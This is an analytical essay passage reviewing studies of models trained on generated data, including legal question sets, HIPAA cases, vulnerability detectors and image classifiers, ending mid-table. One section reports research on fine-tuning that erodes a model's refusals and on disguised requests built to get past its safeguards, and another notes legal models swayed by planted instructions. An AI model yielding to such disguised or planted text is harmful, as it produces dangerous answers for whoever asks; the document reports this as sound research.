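Bashir and colleagues compared two ways of turning German statutes into training data. In the simpler method, GPT-4 received a section of a statute and wrote questions and answers in one step. It used section 857 of the Civil Code, under which possession passes to the heir, to write a question about which provision governs the inheritance of possession.

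The second method generated questions at four levels of difficulty. At the third level, the question based on the same section was a story about a tenant who dies, an heir who can't travel for a few days and an acquaintance who removes valuables from the locked flat. A reviewing model then discarded questions that couldn't be answered from the statute, unsupported answers and near-duplicates.

| Level | Type of question | Generated | Kept | Share of final set |
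|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the section says | 12,048 | 9,993 | 41.8% |
| 2 | A client's question in everyday language | 12,194 | 8,986 | 37.6% |
| 3 | A short scenario under one section | 7,094 | 4,485 | 18.8% |
| 4 | A scenario that needs several sections | 441 | 441 | 1.8% |

Only 441 of the 23,905 remaining pairs therefore covered combined cases. Most rejections came from the first two levels, as Bashir and colleagues report, but the third-level scenarios had the highest rejection rate, at 37%, compared with 17% and 26% for the first two levels. The reviewer's instructions were to be "strict and literal" and to use only the clause it was given. A scenario contains facts that the clause doesn't mention, so a literal reviewer has more to object to.

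The combined questions may also involve less interaction between provisions than they appear to. In the published example, a couple has separated and one of them has filed for divorce. A creditor seizes property from the other spouse's flat, and then the spouse who owes the money dies. The question asks for three rules, and the answer gives one section for each. It doesn't discuss whether the rule on divorce still applies when a spouse dies before the divorce, which is where the provisions would interact.

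Bashir and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on each dataset. They tested the models on sections of the Civil Code kept out of the training data and on real legal documents from the web, including court decisions and legal opinions. GPT-4.1 graded the free-form answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and training data | Civil Code, free answers | Real documents, free answers | Civil Code, multiple choice | Real documents, multiple choice |
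|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no legal tuning | 39.2 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama, one-step | 37.6 | 35.4 | 64.2 | 59.9 |
| Llama, difficulty-graded | 59.2 | 55.4 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| Gemma, no legal tuning | 36.8 | 38.7 | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemma, one-step | 46.6 | 41.8 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Gemma, difficulty-graded | 76.4 | 54.5 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.7 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 72.0 |

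Training on the one-step data made Llama worse at answering questions about real documents but made Gemma slightly better. Training on the difficulty-graded data improved both models on all four tests, so data generated entirely from statutes can help a model with documents it was not trained on.

The study can't establish which part of the second method helped, because the difficulty-graded dataset was also 50% larger than the one-step dataset, and only the difficulty-graded questions went through a reviewer. The one-step prompt described GPT-4 as qualified in the Criminal Code, Social Code and Basic Law but didn't mention the Civil Code, which supplied two of the four tests. The omission may only be a slip in the wording.

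### Why the tuned model trails GPT-5 on real documents

With free-form answers, the tuned Gemma beat GPT-5 by 1.7 points on the Civil Code but trailed it by 22.7 points on real documents. The lead is small enough to be due to chance, since the test had 715 questions, but the deficit is far too large for that.

This pattern is expected when a test shares a source with the training data. The Civil Code questions used new sections, but those sections came from the same code as much of the training data. Tuning raised Gemma's score by 39.6 points on that test and by 15.8 points on real documents. A developer who ran only the first test would conclude that a small open model performed about as well as GPT-5.

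Atypical disputes may not have caused the difference. The questions about real documents test reading rather than the ability to decide a dispute, because the model receives a passage that contains the answer. In the published example, the model must identify which rules apply to ending a lease during the pandemic, and the passage includes the rule that landlords may not end a lease over rent that went unpaid because of the pandemic. Many passages also contain irrelevant text and formatting errors, so Gemma may be worse than GPT-5 at finding an answer in a messy document.

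On the multiple-choice test with real documents, Gemma scored 71.2% and GPT-5 72.0%, so the large gap appears only when the models must write their own answers. Before its legal tuning, Gemma trailed GPT-5 by 38.5 points on written answers, so the generated data narrowed that gap.

Current general-purpose models also have difficulty with written answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 expert-checked questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were right. The models had no internet access, so the test measured recall. They were not tuned on questions generated from Colombian statutes, so such data can't explain every weak legal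 answer.

### GoldCoin and the health privacy cases

An older study, *GOLDCOIN*, comes closer to testing models on real disputes. Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) generated cases from the privacy rule under HIPAA, a US law that limits how doctors, insurers and others may share health information. They split the rule into 691 provisions, which they call norms. GPT-4 identified 269 that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one, then wrote stories for each of these 309, and the team kept one story per norm.

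Each story had to relate only to its own norm and include the sender and recipient of the information, the person it concerned and the type of information. In one example, a nurse sends patient records to a health official because she believes in good faith that her hospital's poor sterilisation is endangering patients. The norm requires whistleblowers to act in good faith. In a real lawsuit, the hospital might well dispute her good faith, but the story states it as a fact.

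Fan and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, now several generations old, on two tasks, deciding whether HIPAA applies to a case and deciding whether it permits or forbids the disclosure. They tested the models on summaries of real US court cases. Llama 2 13B improved from 91.1% to 99.5% on the first task, and its macro-F1 score on the second rose from 56.7 to 64.8 out of 100. Macro-F1 gives the permitted and forbidden cases equal weight, even though far fewer were forbidden.

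The published percentages correspond to 87 permitted and 20 forbidden cases, which makes it possible to see where the improvement came from.

| Model | Permitted cases recognised, before and after tuning (of 87) | Violations recognised, before and after tuning (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 42 → 64 | 8 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 52 → 80 | 8 → 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 → 68 | 18 → 13 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59 → 72 | 11 → 10 |

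Tuning made all four models better at recognising permitted disclosures, but three of them recognised fewer violations. The untuned Mistral had also wrongly classed 51 permitted disclosures as violations, so the change was not entirely a loss. But a program that always answered "permitted" would have been right in 81% of cases, more often than any of the tuned models.

Most of the training cases were permitted disclosures, which might have biased the models. To check, Fan and colleagues generated enough extra violations to balance the set. The F1 score for violations rose by one point for Llama 2 13B and fell by four for Mistral. The extra cases came from the same 40 norms, so they added more examples of the same kinds of violation.

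### The cases that GoldCoin left out

After writing a story, GPT-4 listed the HIPAA provisions that applied to it. A filter deleted the story if these provisions didn't match the original norm or if the story's outcome differed from the norm's. This meant that a disclosure written to illustrate a permission could not be illegal for another reason.

The filter did improve the results. Removing the check on norms lowered macro-F1 on the second task by about 3.5 points for both Llama 2 13B and Mistral. Many of the deleted stories were presumably mistakes, and two experts who reviewed the final set found more than 98% of the cases valid. But a set of valid cases can still leave out situations in which two norms conflict.

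Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method "fails to incorporate the interconnections among these norms", although real judgments may depend on several at once. They labelled a disclosure in the court cases as legal only if at least one norm permitted it and none forbade it. A model trained on one norm at a time gets no examples of a permission that another norm overrides. This might explain why tuning didn't help most of the models find violations, but the study didn't test this explanation.

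The team also did not generate cases from norms that only define a term, set a requirement or state an exception. Some exceptions were still included, because some permissions contain their own.

Two other design choices make the results harder to interpret. For the first task, the 309 training cases where HIPAA applied were generated, while the 309 where it did not apply were real. A model could therefore learn to tell GPT-4's stories from court documents without learning anything about HIPAA. Testing on real cases should expose this shortcut, but GPT-4 had rewritten the HIPAA test cases as short stories. One begins with an 88-year-old woman who "found herself at the center of a complex legal and medical situation". The published example of a case outside HIPAA, about tax records, still has docket numbers and citations. If other test cases differed in the same way, the shortcut would work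 on them too. The untuned Llama's score of 91.1% suggests that most of the cases were easy to tell apart even without fine-tuning.

The step meant to add variety is also odd. For each norm, the team compared the candidate stories with other stories using ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share. The paper reports that they kept the story with the highest score "to ensure optimal diversity", but a high score means that a story is similar to the others. This may be an error in the description. Random selection gave slightly worse results, so the step helped in some way, but the paper's explanation doesn't fit the procedure it describes.

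Neither GoldCoin nor the German study trained a comparison model on real disputes with known outcomes. Both suggest that training on generated cases is better than no legal tuning, but neither measured how much a model loses by learning from generated cases instead of real ones.

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the successor to GoldCoin, provides more evidence on cases that involve several laws. It added cases under other laws and tested general-purpose models, which found two groups of cases hardest. One group contained 70 real cases from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which typically involve several laws at once, including the US Constitution. The other contained 3,000 cases that GPT-4o wrote from an official questionnaire about the EU's AI Act, because no court cases existed yet. Generated cases are therefore not always easy. But *Context Reasoner* (2025), which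 trained models on the benchmark, split the cases at random into training and test sets, so its AI Act results come from testing models on generated cases from the same source as their training cases.

### Irrelevant facts and altered facts

Other recent tests change the facts of a case and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant facts and opinions to US bankruptcy cases, in which people can protect some of their property from creditors. One such fact is a savings account in the debtor's name that holds a nephew's money. In four simpler tasks, these distractions had little effect on the strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5. In the hardest task, finding the best way to protect all of the debtor's property, they lowered the score of every reasoning model.

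Complications also lowered scores more together than separately. On the hardest task, increasing the number of possessions from two to eight lowered GPT-5's F1 score by only 0.034. But its score fell from 0.933 in the basic set of cases to 0.404 in the advanced set, which combined more possessions with more changes of address and more states' laws. These tests still leave out Hart's penumbra. Servantez and colleagues excluded rules that depend on judgments, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", because a program calculates the correct answers.

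Even text unrelated to the law can affect a model's answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a small test of three OpenAI models on multiple-choice legal questions surrounded by descriptions of scenery. The added text changed the models' accuracy by different amounts, sometimes in opposite directions.

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) modified Chinese criminal cases in two ways. When they altered a fact that should change which statutes apply, GPT-5.2 changed its answer about 74% of the time. When they added misleading material that should have made no difference, such as invented legal authorities or instructions to reach a particular verdict, GPT-5.2 gave exactly the same list of statutes only 6% of the time. This measure is strict, because adding or dropping one statute counts as a change, but the model was clearly vulnerable to adversarial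 inputs.

None of these studies traces a failure to generated training data, and most of them test general-purpose models whose training data is undisclosed. Chen and colleagues' results for DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model from 2023 whose developers used statutes when generating its training data, come closest to showing such a link. On ordinary cases, its F1 score for identifying the relevant offences was 69.3 out of 100, close to GPT-4o's 70.0. On cases that required a separate answer for each defendant, DISC-LawLLM scored 1.0 and GPT-4o scored 65.2.

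Difficult law probably doesn't fully explain a score that low. DISC-LawLLM also did very badly at identifying the defendants, so it may have failed to follow the task instructions or the required format. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the cases with several defendants than on the ordinary ones, which suggests that having more defendants doesn't by itself make the law much harder to apply.

The ordinary cases provide a fairer comparison. Besides the provision on the offence itself, a Chinese criminal case often involves general provisions, such as those on attempts, accomplices and voluntary surrender. DISC-LawLLM identified 75% of the provisions on specific offences but only 2% of the general ones. A model that had learned one provision at a time might well name the offence and miss the general provisions. But GPT-4o identified only 36% of the general provisions and GPT-5.2 only 46%, so models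 with very different training share the weakness to some degree.

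## Do security models trained on textbook vulnerabilities find real ones?

Researchers can confirm a software flaw by running the program and watching it fail, so they can train a detector on textbook flaws and count how many known real flaws it finds. Detectors trained this way do much worse on real code, but so do many detectors trained on real code. A drop in the score alone therefore doesn't show that the textbook examples caused it.

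### The catalogue and the test suite

The CWE catalogue describes kinds of mistakes. For example, entry 121 covers writing past the end of a buffer on the stack, and entry 416 covers using memory after the program has released it. A separate public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records flaws in particular products.

The Juliet test suite consists of small programs based on CWE entries, used to test static analysers, which search code for flaws without running it. *Learning to map source code to software vulnerability using code-as-a-graph* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used about 64,000 Juliet test cases covering 118 types of weakness. Each case contains a flawed version and a corrected one.

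Juliet has strengths as training data. Arasteh and Hauser (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery*, point out that its programs are easy to compile and quite varied, and that some of the flaws span several functions. Each case also has a number indicating how complex its logic and data flow are. But people inserted the flaws by hand, and the functions are small. Coverage is uneven too, with 7,871 samples for entry 121 and only 520 for entry 416.

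### A textbook flaw and a real one

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a teaching example of CWE entry 761. The function, about a dozen lines long, searches a string by moving a pointer forward one character at a time. It then frees the memory from where the pointer stopped, when it should free it from the start. A comment beginning "FLAW" marks the mistake.

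*VELVET* (Ding, Suneja and colleagues, 2021) gives a real example from FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. A function of about 160 lines sets a position counter to 0 instead of −4 on line 16. Nothing goes wrong until line 146, when the program uses a position calculated from that counter and writes outside the array that holds the picture. Neither line looks wrong by itself. To find the flaw, a reader has to connect them across 130 lines of code and work out which values the counter can take in between.

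Both flaws fit their CWE entries, but the FFmpeg flaw is harder to find because of the code around it, which CWE entries don't describe. If a generator works only from the entry, nothing prompts it to add a hundred lines of video decoding between the cause and the effect.

### Juliet-trained detectors on real code

Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues tested four published detector designs on two sets of real functions, one from the Chromium browser and Debian Linux, and the other from FFmpeg and QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware. The developers of one design had trained it on Juliet and Draper, the latter a collection of 1.27 million functions, mostly from open-source projects, labelled by static analysers. The table gives that design's F1 score out of 100.

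| Training data | Score its developers reported | Chromium and Debian | FFmpeg and QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 84 | 11 | 38 |
| Draper | 57 | 24 | 47 |
| Other functions from the same real set | – | 15 | 46 |

The Juliet-trained version did very badly on real code, but replacing Juliet with real functions from the same projects as the test raised the score by only four points on one set and eight on the other. Most of the drop from 84 therefore remained without the textbook examples. Draper gave the best results of the three training sets. Its size probably helped, since the Chromium and Debian set has only about 18,000 functions.

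The F1 score also depends on how common flaws are in the test. About 45% of the functions are vulnerable in both Juliet and the FFmpeg and QEMU set, compared with 9% in the Chromium and Debian set. A program that labeled every function vulnerable would score 62 on the first two and 17 on the third. Part of the fall from 84 to 11 comes from the rarity of flaws in Chromium and Debian. The fall from 84 to 38 on FFmpeg and QEMU is a fairer comparison, and still large. The figure of 11 may also be unreliable, because the accuracy published with it (38%) would be possible only if about 60% of the functions were vulnerable.

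The original score of 84 may have been too high. After the detector's preparation step, which simplifies the code, 69% of the Juliet samples were duplicates, so a random split puts copies of the same code in both the training and test sets. In the two real sets, only 9% and 21% of samples were duplicates after the same step. Programs generated from templates are especially prone to this problem because their variants differ in details that the preparation step removes.

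Across all the designs, the F1 score fell by an average of 73% when Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues used the detectors as originally trained, and by 54% when they retrained them on real code. Some of the detectors in the 73% average had originally been trained on real code, so that drop can't be attributed entirely to synthetic data.

Ding and colleagues set the harder task of finding the exact line where a flaw takes effect. They first trained their detector, VELVET, on about 24,000 flawed Juliet functions. On other Juliet functions, it chose the right line 99.6% of the time. They then trained it further on real functions and tested it on the most recent ones. On functions known to contain a flaw, VELVET found the line 43.6% of the time, and its predictions were seven lines off on average. When it also had to decide whether a function contained a flaw, it found the line 30.1% of the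 time.

That is useful to a programmer, and much better than the 6.7% that a conventional static analyser achieved on the same functions. But the near-perfect Juliet score gave almost no indication of how much harder real code would be. Ding and colleagues also used only functions with a single flawed line, so VELVET was never tested on a combined case.

Suneja and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained and tested a detector separately on each dataset. Its F1 score was 0.87 on Juliet and 0.5 on Draper. Because the detector tested on Draper was also trained on Draper, the lower score shows only that real code is harder. It doesn't show whether a detector trained on Juliet would fail on real code.

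### Two detectors, the same data, and 2 or 17 flaws

The best evidence that training on Juliet can be useful comes from Bin2vec and BinHunter, two detectors that examine compiled programs, for which the source code may not be available. After both were trained on Juliet, Arasteh and Hauser tested them on 24 real vulnerable functions from old Debian packages. Bin2vec found 2 and BinHunter found 17.

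*Bin2vec* (2020) reports that its model was more than 80% accurate on Juliet itself for almost every type of weakness, and more than 90% accurate for many. Juliet's artificial examples alone can't explain Bin2vec's score of 2 out of 24, because BinHunter learned from the same suite.

The main difference was how much code each detector examined at once. Bin2vec converts a whole function into a single description. A flaw makes up much of that description in a ten-line Juliet function, but only a tiny part in a real function of several hundred lines, where the rest describes what the function is for. Arasteh and Hauser argue that a detector trained on whole functions mainly learns their purpose.

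BinHunter first extracts the part of the function relevant to a possible flaw. During training, it locates this part using the flaw's known position. During testing, it starts from calls to outside functions and collects the instructions connected to them. The extracted code is about as small as a Juliet example, even when it comes from a very large function, so real cases look more like the training cases.

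BinHunter also tracks how data moves through the program, while Bin2vec tracks only the order in which instructions run. Most of Bin2vec's mistakes on Juliet involved complicated data flow, so this second change probably helped too, but the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

The figure of 17 is also uncertain, because with only 24 functions, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Arasteh and Hauser first tested BinHunter at the exact location of each flaw, which a real user wouldn't know, and they do not make clear whether the 17 detections depended on this information. The count also leaves out false alarms. Even so, changing the method, with no new training data, raised detection from almost none of the flaws to most of them.

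### Real training data can be worse than none

Researchers who want to avoid textbook examples usually collect fixes from real projects. They label the version of a function before the fix as vulnerable and the version after it as safe. But programmers often make other changes at the same time, such as tidying up nearby code, so this method also labels harmless functions as vulnerable.

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, measured how much this matters. They built an independent test set, BenchVul, from the 25 types of weakness that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Half of its functions are vulnerable and half are the repaired versions, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. They also built a cleaned training set, TitanVul, from seven public collections. Removing duplicates within each collection cut about 305,000 pairs of functions to about 101,000. They then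 used one language model to assess whether each change repaired a flaw, a second to critique that assessment and a third to give a final score. This review and the removal of further duplicates left fewer than 39,000 pairs.

The table shows the accuracy of UniXcoder, a small model for code, after training on different collections.

| Training data | Held-out part of the same collection | BenchVul |
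|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| All the public collections, without duplicates | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% |
| TitanVul plus generated examples | – | 87.4% |

BigVul consists of real code, but many of its labels are wrong. Earlier research found that only about a quarter of its samples were genuine repairs. The model trained on it scored 77.6% on BigVul's own test, but it classified about 89% of the BenchVul functions as vulnerable, whether or not they had been repaired, so it would have been of no practical use.

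Cleaning the data seems to have mattered more than quantity. The model trained on TitanVul, a selection from the public collections, scored 12 points higher than the one trained on all of them.

The revised version of *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* splits each dataset by date, so that models train on older flaws and are tested on newer ones. With this split, UniXcoder's score on CVEfixes' own test dropped from 71.3% to 51.2%, while its score on real BenchVul cases was 76.6%, so the apparent fall from CVEfixes to BenchVul became a rise. The original random split had probably put similar code in both the training and test sets. Models trained on BigVul still did poorly on real cases, scoring 66.7% on BigVul's own test and about 52% on BenchVul.

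The TitanVul model did better on an independent test, BenchVul, than on its own collection, partly because BenchVul contains only flaws that a reader can understand from a single function. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many real vulnerabilities involve several functions. Restricting the test to single-function flaws makes the labels far more reliable, but it also excludes many of the flaws that are hardest to recognise. BenchVul's cases are therefore independent, but they are not a representative sample of real vulnerabilities.

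The revised paper also shows how a detector can learn to recognise code that merely looks risky. In two other collections, the safe examples were ordinary functions from the same projects rather than repaired versions of the vulnerable ones. Models trained on one of these collections, Real-Vul, scored above 96% on its own test but about 50% on BenchVul. They could tell risky-looking code from ordinary code, but not vulnerable code from its repaired version.

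### The generator that also wrote the test

The 87.4% in the last row of the table looks like a strong result for generated data. Li and colleagues generated the extra examples because some dangerous weaknesses hardly appear in public collections. Their merged data contained only 39 cases of entry 798, which covers passwords and other credentials written into the program.

Their generation framework starts from a CWE number and its description, so its output is synthetic data derived from a reference text. One model invents an application and a way to attack it, varying the programming language, users and purpose. A second writes the vulnerable code, a third repairs it and a fourth checks both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the initial data, and GPT-4o checked it. The team added 100 vulnerable functions and their repairs for each of the 25 weaknesses. These additions made up about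 6% of the enlarged training set.

The same framework also supplied most of BenchVul. The revised paper reduces the list to 21 weaknesses because some entries overlapped. Of the 1,050 vulnerable functions in its test, 860 (82%) are generated and 190 are real. No function appears in both the training data and the test, but the same framework produced cases for both, so BenchVul mostly tests the generated training examples against cases from the same source.

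The revised paper reports the two parts separately, using a different small model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training data | Real test cases | Generated test cases |
|---|---|---|
| TitanVul | 88.1% | 78.5% |
| TitanVul plus generated examples | 93.2% | 88.8% |
| Gain | 5.1 points | 10.3 points |

The gain on generated cases was twice as large. There were also far more of them, so they account for about 90% of the additional correct answers on the whole test. Most of the rise from 76.7% to 87.4% in the earlier version presumably came from them too, although that version did not separate the parts.

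The gain on real cases matters more, and it is encouraging. The real part contains 380 functions, including the repaired versions, so 5.1 points means about 19 more correct answers. The baseline had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over three training runs, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

It also applies to a narrow range of flaws. The real cases cover only seven of the 21 weaknesses in BenchVul, and 149 of the 190 cases involve SQL injection, command injection or cross-site scripting. In all three, a program treats text from a user as instructions. These flaws are among the best documented in software, and the public collections already contain many examples of them.

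Entry 798 is one of those 14. Accuracy on it rose from 58.7% to 86.3%, and Li and colleagues present this as a leading example of how generated data compensates for scarcity. But every test case for it came from the generator, so the increase shows that the model got better at recognising how the generator writes hard-coded passwords. The test results do not measure whether it also got better at finding the ones that programmers leave in real software.

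### Scanning a whole project

Security teams scan entire projects, where almost every function is safe. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Real-Vul dataset to imitate this. Its test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions among more than 900,000 others, or about one in 820.

Such low rates make false alarms the main problem. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would find 999 flaws and raise more than 45,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

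LineVul, a detector trained on BigVul, had an F1 score of 90 out of 100 on BigVul's own test but only 2 on whole projects. It still caught 90% of the vulnerable functions in those projects, but it raised 114,629 false alarms. Some of these may be real flaws that nobody had reported, which is why Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues call the functions not known to be vulnerable "uncertain" rather than safe. Unreported flaws can hardly explain more than a small fraction of the false alarms, though.

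Another detector in the study, DeepWukong, fell from 93 to 2. Its original training data was synthetic, but the team had retrained it on real code from BigVul before the second test, so the drop doesn't show that textbook examples failed. Both results show how detectors perform on whole projects after training on an unrealistic mixture of real vulnerable and safe code.

Training on realistic proportions did not solve the problem either. When LineVul was trained on Real-Vul's own training set, it was right 99% of the time but found essentially none of the flaws, because calling everything safe is almost always correct. Developers who generate equal numbers of flawed and corrected programs avoid this outcome, but their detectors are then calibrated to a far higher rate of flaws than real code has.

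### Scripted attacks and real attackers

Most vulnerabilities are mistakes made by programmers who were not trying to fool a detector. However, systems that detect network intrusions or employees misusing their access have to recognise people who want to go unnoticed.

Organisations rarely publish records of real incidents, so developers often stage their own. They run a list of known attacks on a test network while a program imitates ordinary office traffic, or they simulate a company and give a few of the simulated employees a script for stealing data. The list or script serves as the reference text. It fixes the order of events, the tools and often the timing, and a detector can learn any of these instead of the behaviour that makes an attack harmful. It may also learn quirks of the test network, such as which machine the attacks came from.

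A model that relied on any of these shortcuts would still score well on further recordings from the same network. A better check is to train on one network and test on another where different people staged the attacks. But both sets of attacks are still scripted, and two teams that worked from the same published descriptions may have staged much the same attacks.

Real attackers can read those descriptions too, and if a defence looks for the documented pattern, they have a reason to depart from it. Their behaviour therefore differs from that pattern more than it would by chance, and it may change again once a new detector comes into use. An average score on recorded attacks can't capture this, because the detector's weakest point is what matters against such an opponent.

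### Current models are much stronger than these detectors

The trained detectors in these studies are small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and many date from 2020 or 2021. Most examine one function at a time and cannot run the code. Li and colleagues also tested two larger general-purpose models from early 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training. Given one function at a time, these models were right on 59% to 66% of the real BenchVul cases, depending on the prompt. The small model trained on TitanVul and generated examples was right on 93.2%.

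The leading models of late 2026 work as agents and find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. An agent can search a whole project and follow a value from one file to another, which is necessary to connect distant lines like those in the FFmpeg example. It can also run the program to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which removes many of the false alarms that made LineVul unusable. The older detectors' scores therefore don't predict what these agents can find.

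## Is the generated data to blame for these failures?

When a model trained on generated cases fails on real ones, the generated data may be the cause, but several other explanations fit the same result. Real training data may also lack the unusual cases. The model may be too small, or may take in too much or too little of each case at once. The labels may be wrong, or the cases may be so hard that no training data would help much.

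### How to tell the explanations apart

Some evidence supports each of these explanations. Unusual cases are easy to miss even in real data. If one patient in 500 has a particular presentation, a random sample of 500 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, found gaps in every training set they examined, including unfiltered web text. The security studies showed how much a detector's design and labels can affect its results. Some cases are also hard for experts, and the physicians in Microsoft's study failed to diagnose most of the difficult journal cases.

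| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The generated data lacks the unusual cases | The same model does better after training on an equal number of real cases, mainly on atypical and combined ones. |
| Real data lacks them too | Training on real cases leaves the model just as weak on atypical ones. |
| The model is too small or badly designed | A different model does much better with the same data. |
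| The labels are wrong | Correcting the labels, without changing the cases, removes most of the errors. |
| The cases are hard | Experts with the same information also fail. |

Several of these can be true at once, so the size of each effect matters. Suppose a model trained on real patients recognises 90% of typical cases and 60% of atypical ones, while the same model trained on generated patients recognises 88% and 40%. The gap is 30 points with real patients and 48 with generated ones, so the generated data accounts for 18 points. If the generated data had instead lowered both scores by 10 points, it would be worse training data, but probably not because it lacked atypical cases.

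### A shortcut that generated data did not reliably worsen

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, compared real and generated training sets of equal size. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models often learn to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The judge was warned by the lawyer" and "The judge warned the lawyer", which are common in a test called HANS.

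The experiment began with six versions of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. Five had already been trained on between 5,000 and 391,722 examples from MultiNLI, a large general collection of sentence pairs, and the sixth had no training on the task. Zhang and Pavlick then trained each version on up to 73,080 further examples, either more MultiNLI pairs or pairs generated by another copy of Llama 2 that had been trained on MultiNLI.

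The researchers expected the generated pairs to raise scores on ordinary examples and lower them on HANS. Of the six versions, only the one that started with 20,000 examples clearly showed this pattern. The version that started with the full collection also got worse on HANS, but its score did not fall steadily as the amount of generated data grew. Still, in most settings, real pairs raised HANS scores more than generated pairs did, or lowered them less.

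The published counts suggest why the effect was small. When the first sentence contained every word of the second, the right answer was "yes" for 90% of the real pairs and 92% of the generated pairs, so the generator had reproduced both the pattern and most of its exceptions.

Zhang and Pavlick also used the generated pairs to build a deliberately biased set in which the shortcut always worked. Models trained on it did worst on almost every test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy fell towards zero.

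Neither result applies directly to data made from reference texts. The ordinary generator had learned from hundreds of thousands of real examples, much like a generator fitted to hospital records. A pipeline that gives a stiff neck to every meningitis patient and to no one else is more like the biased set. Most pipelines probably fall between the two, and the experiment did not test how the damage grows as exceptions become rarer.

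### Human-written data can also weaken a model

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) made a different comparison, using adversarial inputs. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, they fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on answers to about 15,000 general questions. The answers came from people, one language model or several. The questions were unrelated to safety, but even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests.

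They then sent the models 886 plain harmful requests and 1,120 disguised with text designed to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the percentage of answers that another model judged seriously harmful. Ranges cover the different sets of model-written answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Small model, plain requests | Small model, disguised | Larger model, plain requests | Larger model, disguised |
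|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 38% | 5% | 14% |
| Human-written answers | 47% | 54% | 24% | 48% |
| Model-written answers | 2–4% | 59–66% | 2–8% | 22–64% |

On plain requests, training on human-written answers did far more damage than training on model-written ones. On disguised requests, model-written answers were somewhat worse for the small model, but for the larger model the result depended on which models had written the answers. The larger model gave seriously harmful answers 22% of the time after training on its own answers and 64% of the time after training on those of a smaller model from the same family. Training on model-written data also tended to preserve the quality of the answers, which makes a harmful answer more useful to the person who asked for it.

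Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human answers changed the models more and so may have erased more of their safety training. The human answers were about a third as long as the generated ones, and their wording was much harder for the models to predict. This explanation doesn't involve missing cases, since every training set used the same questions. The study is good evidence that human data doesn't always make a model more robust, but it gives little indication of how a medical model would handle a patient who hides a headache to stay out of hospital.

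The judge was also an untuned copy of the larger model under test, so its tendencies may have affected the scores. The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have reduced the effect of every dataset.

### Generated pictures lose to real ones

Image researchers have run cleaner comparisons, partly because Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on a public collection of 2 billion captioned pictures. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) used that collection to test whether generated pictures have any advantage over relevant ones taken directly from it.

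In one study, researchers fine-tuned an image model on either real or generated pictures for five recognition tasks. A language model turned each category name, such as "Airbus A320", into captions, and Stable Diffusion generated pictures from the captions. With equal numbers of pictures, training on real ones worked as well as or better than training on generated ones in every task. The difference was largest for types of aircraft, where accuracy was 64.9% without fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated pictures and 82.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 real ones. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match the benefit of 15,000 real ones.

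Geng and colleagues also tested two possible causes. Generated pictures have faint blurs and other artefacts, and they often get details wrong, such as the number of engines on an A320. To separate these causes, the team passed real pictures partway through the generator, which added artefacts but kept details such as the engines correct. For aircraft, even slight artefacts lowered accuracy. But pictures with fairly strong artefacts and correct details still made better training data than fully generated ones, so the content mattered too.

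This is strong evidence that generated data can cause a failure, because the model, the task and the number of pictures stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about the loss of atypical cases, because an A320 with too many engines is a mistake, not a typical A320, and Geng and colleagues did not report results for unusual pictures separately.

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) did test models on unusual pictures. The table compares two pairs of its models. Both ResNet-50 models learned from about 1.2 million pictures, and both CLIP models from roughly 400 million. The first row gives accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the other rows give the share of its normal accuracy that each model kept under harder conditions.

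| | ResNet-50, real pictures | ResNet-50, generated | CLIP, real pictures | CLIP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
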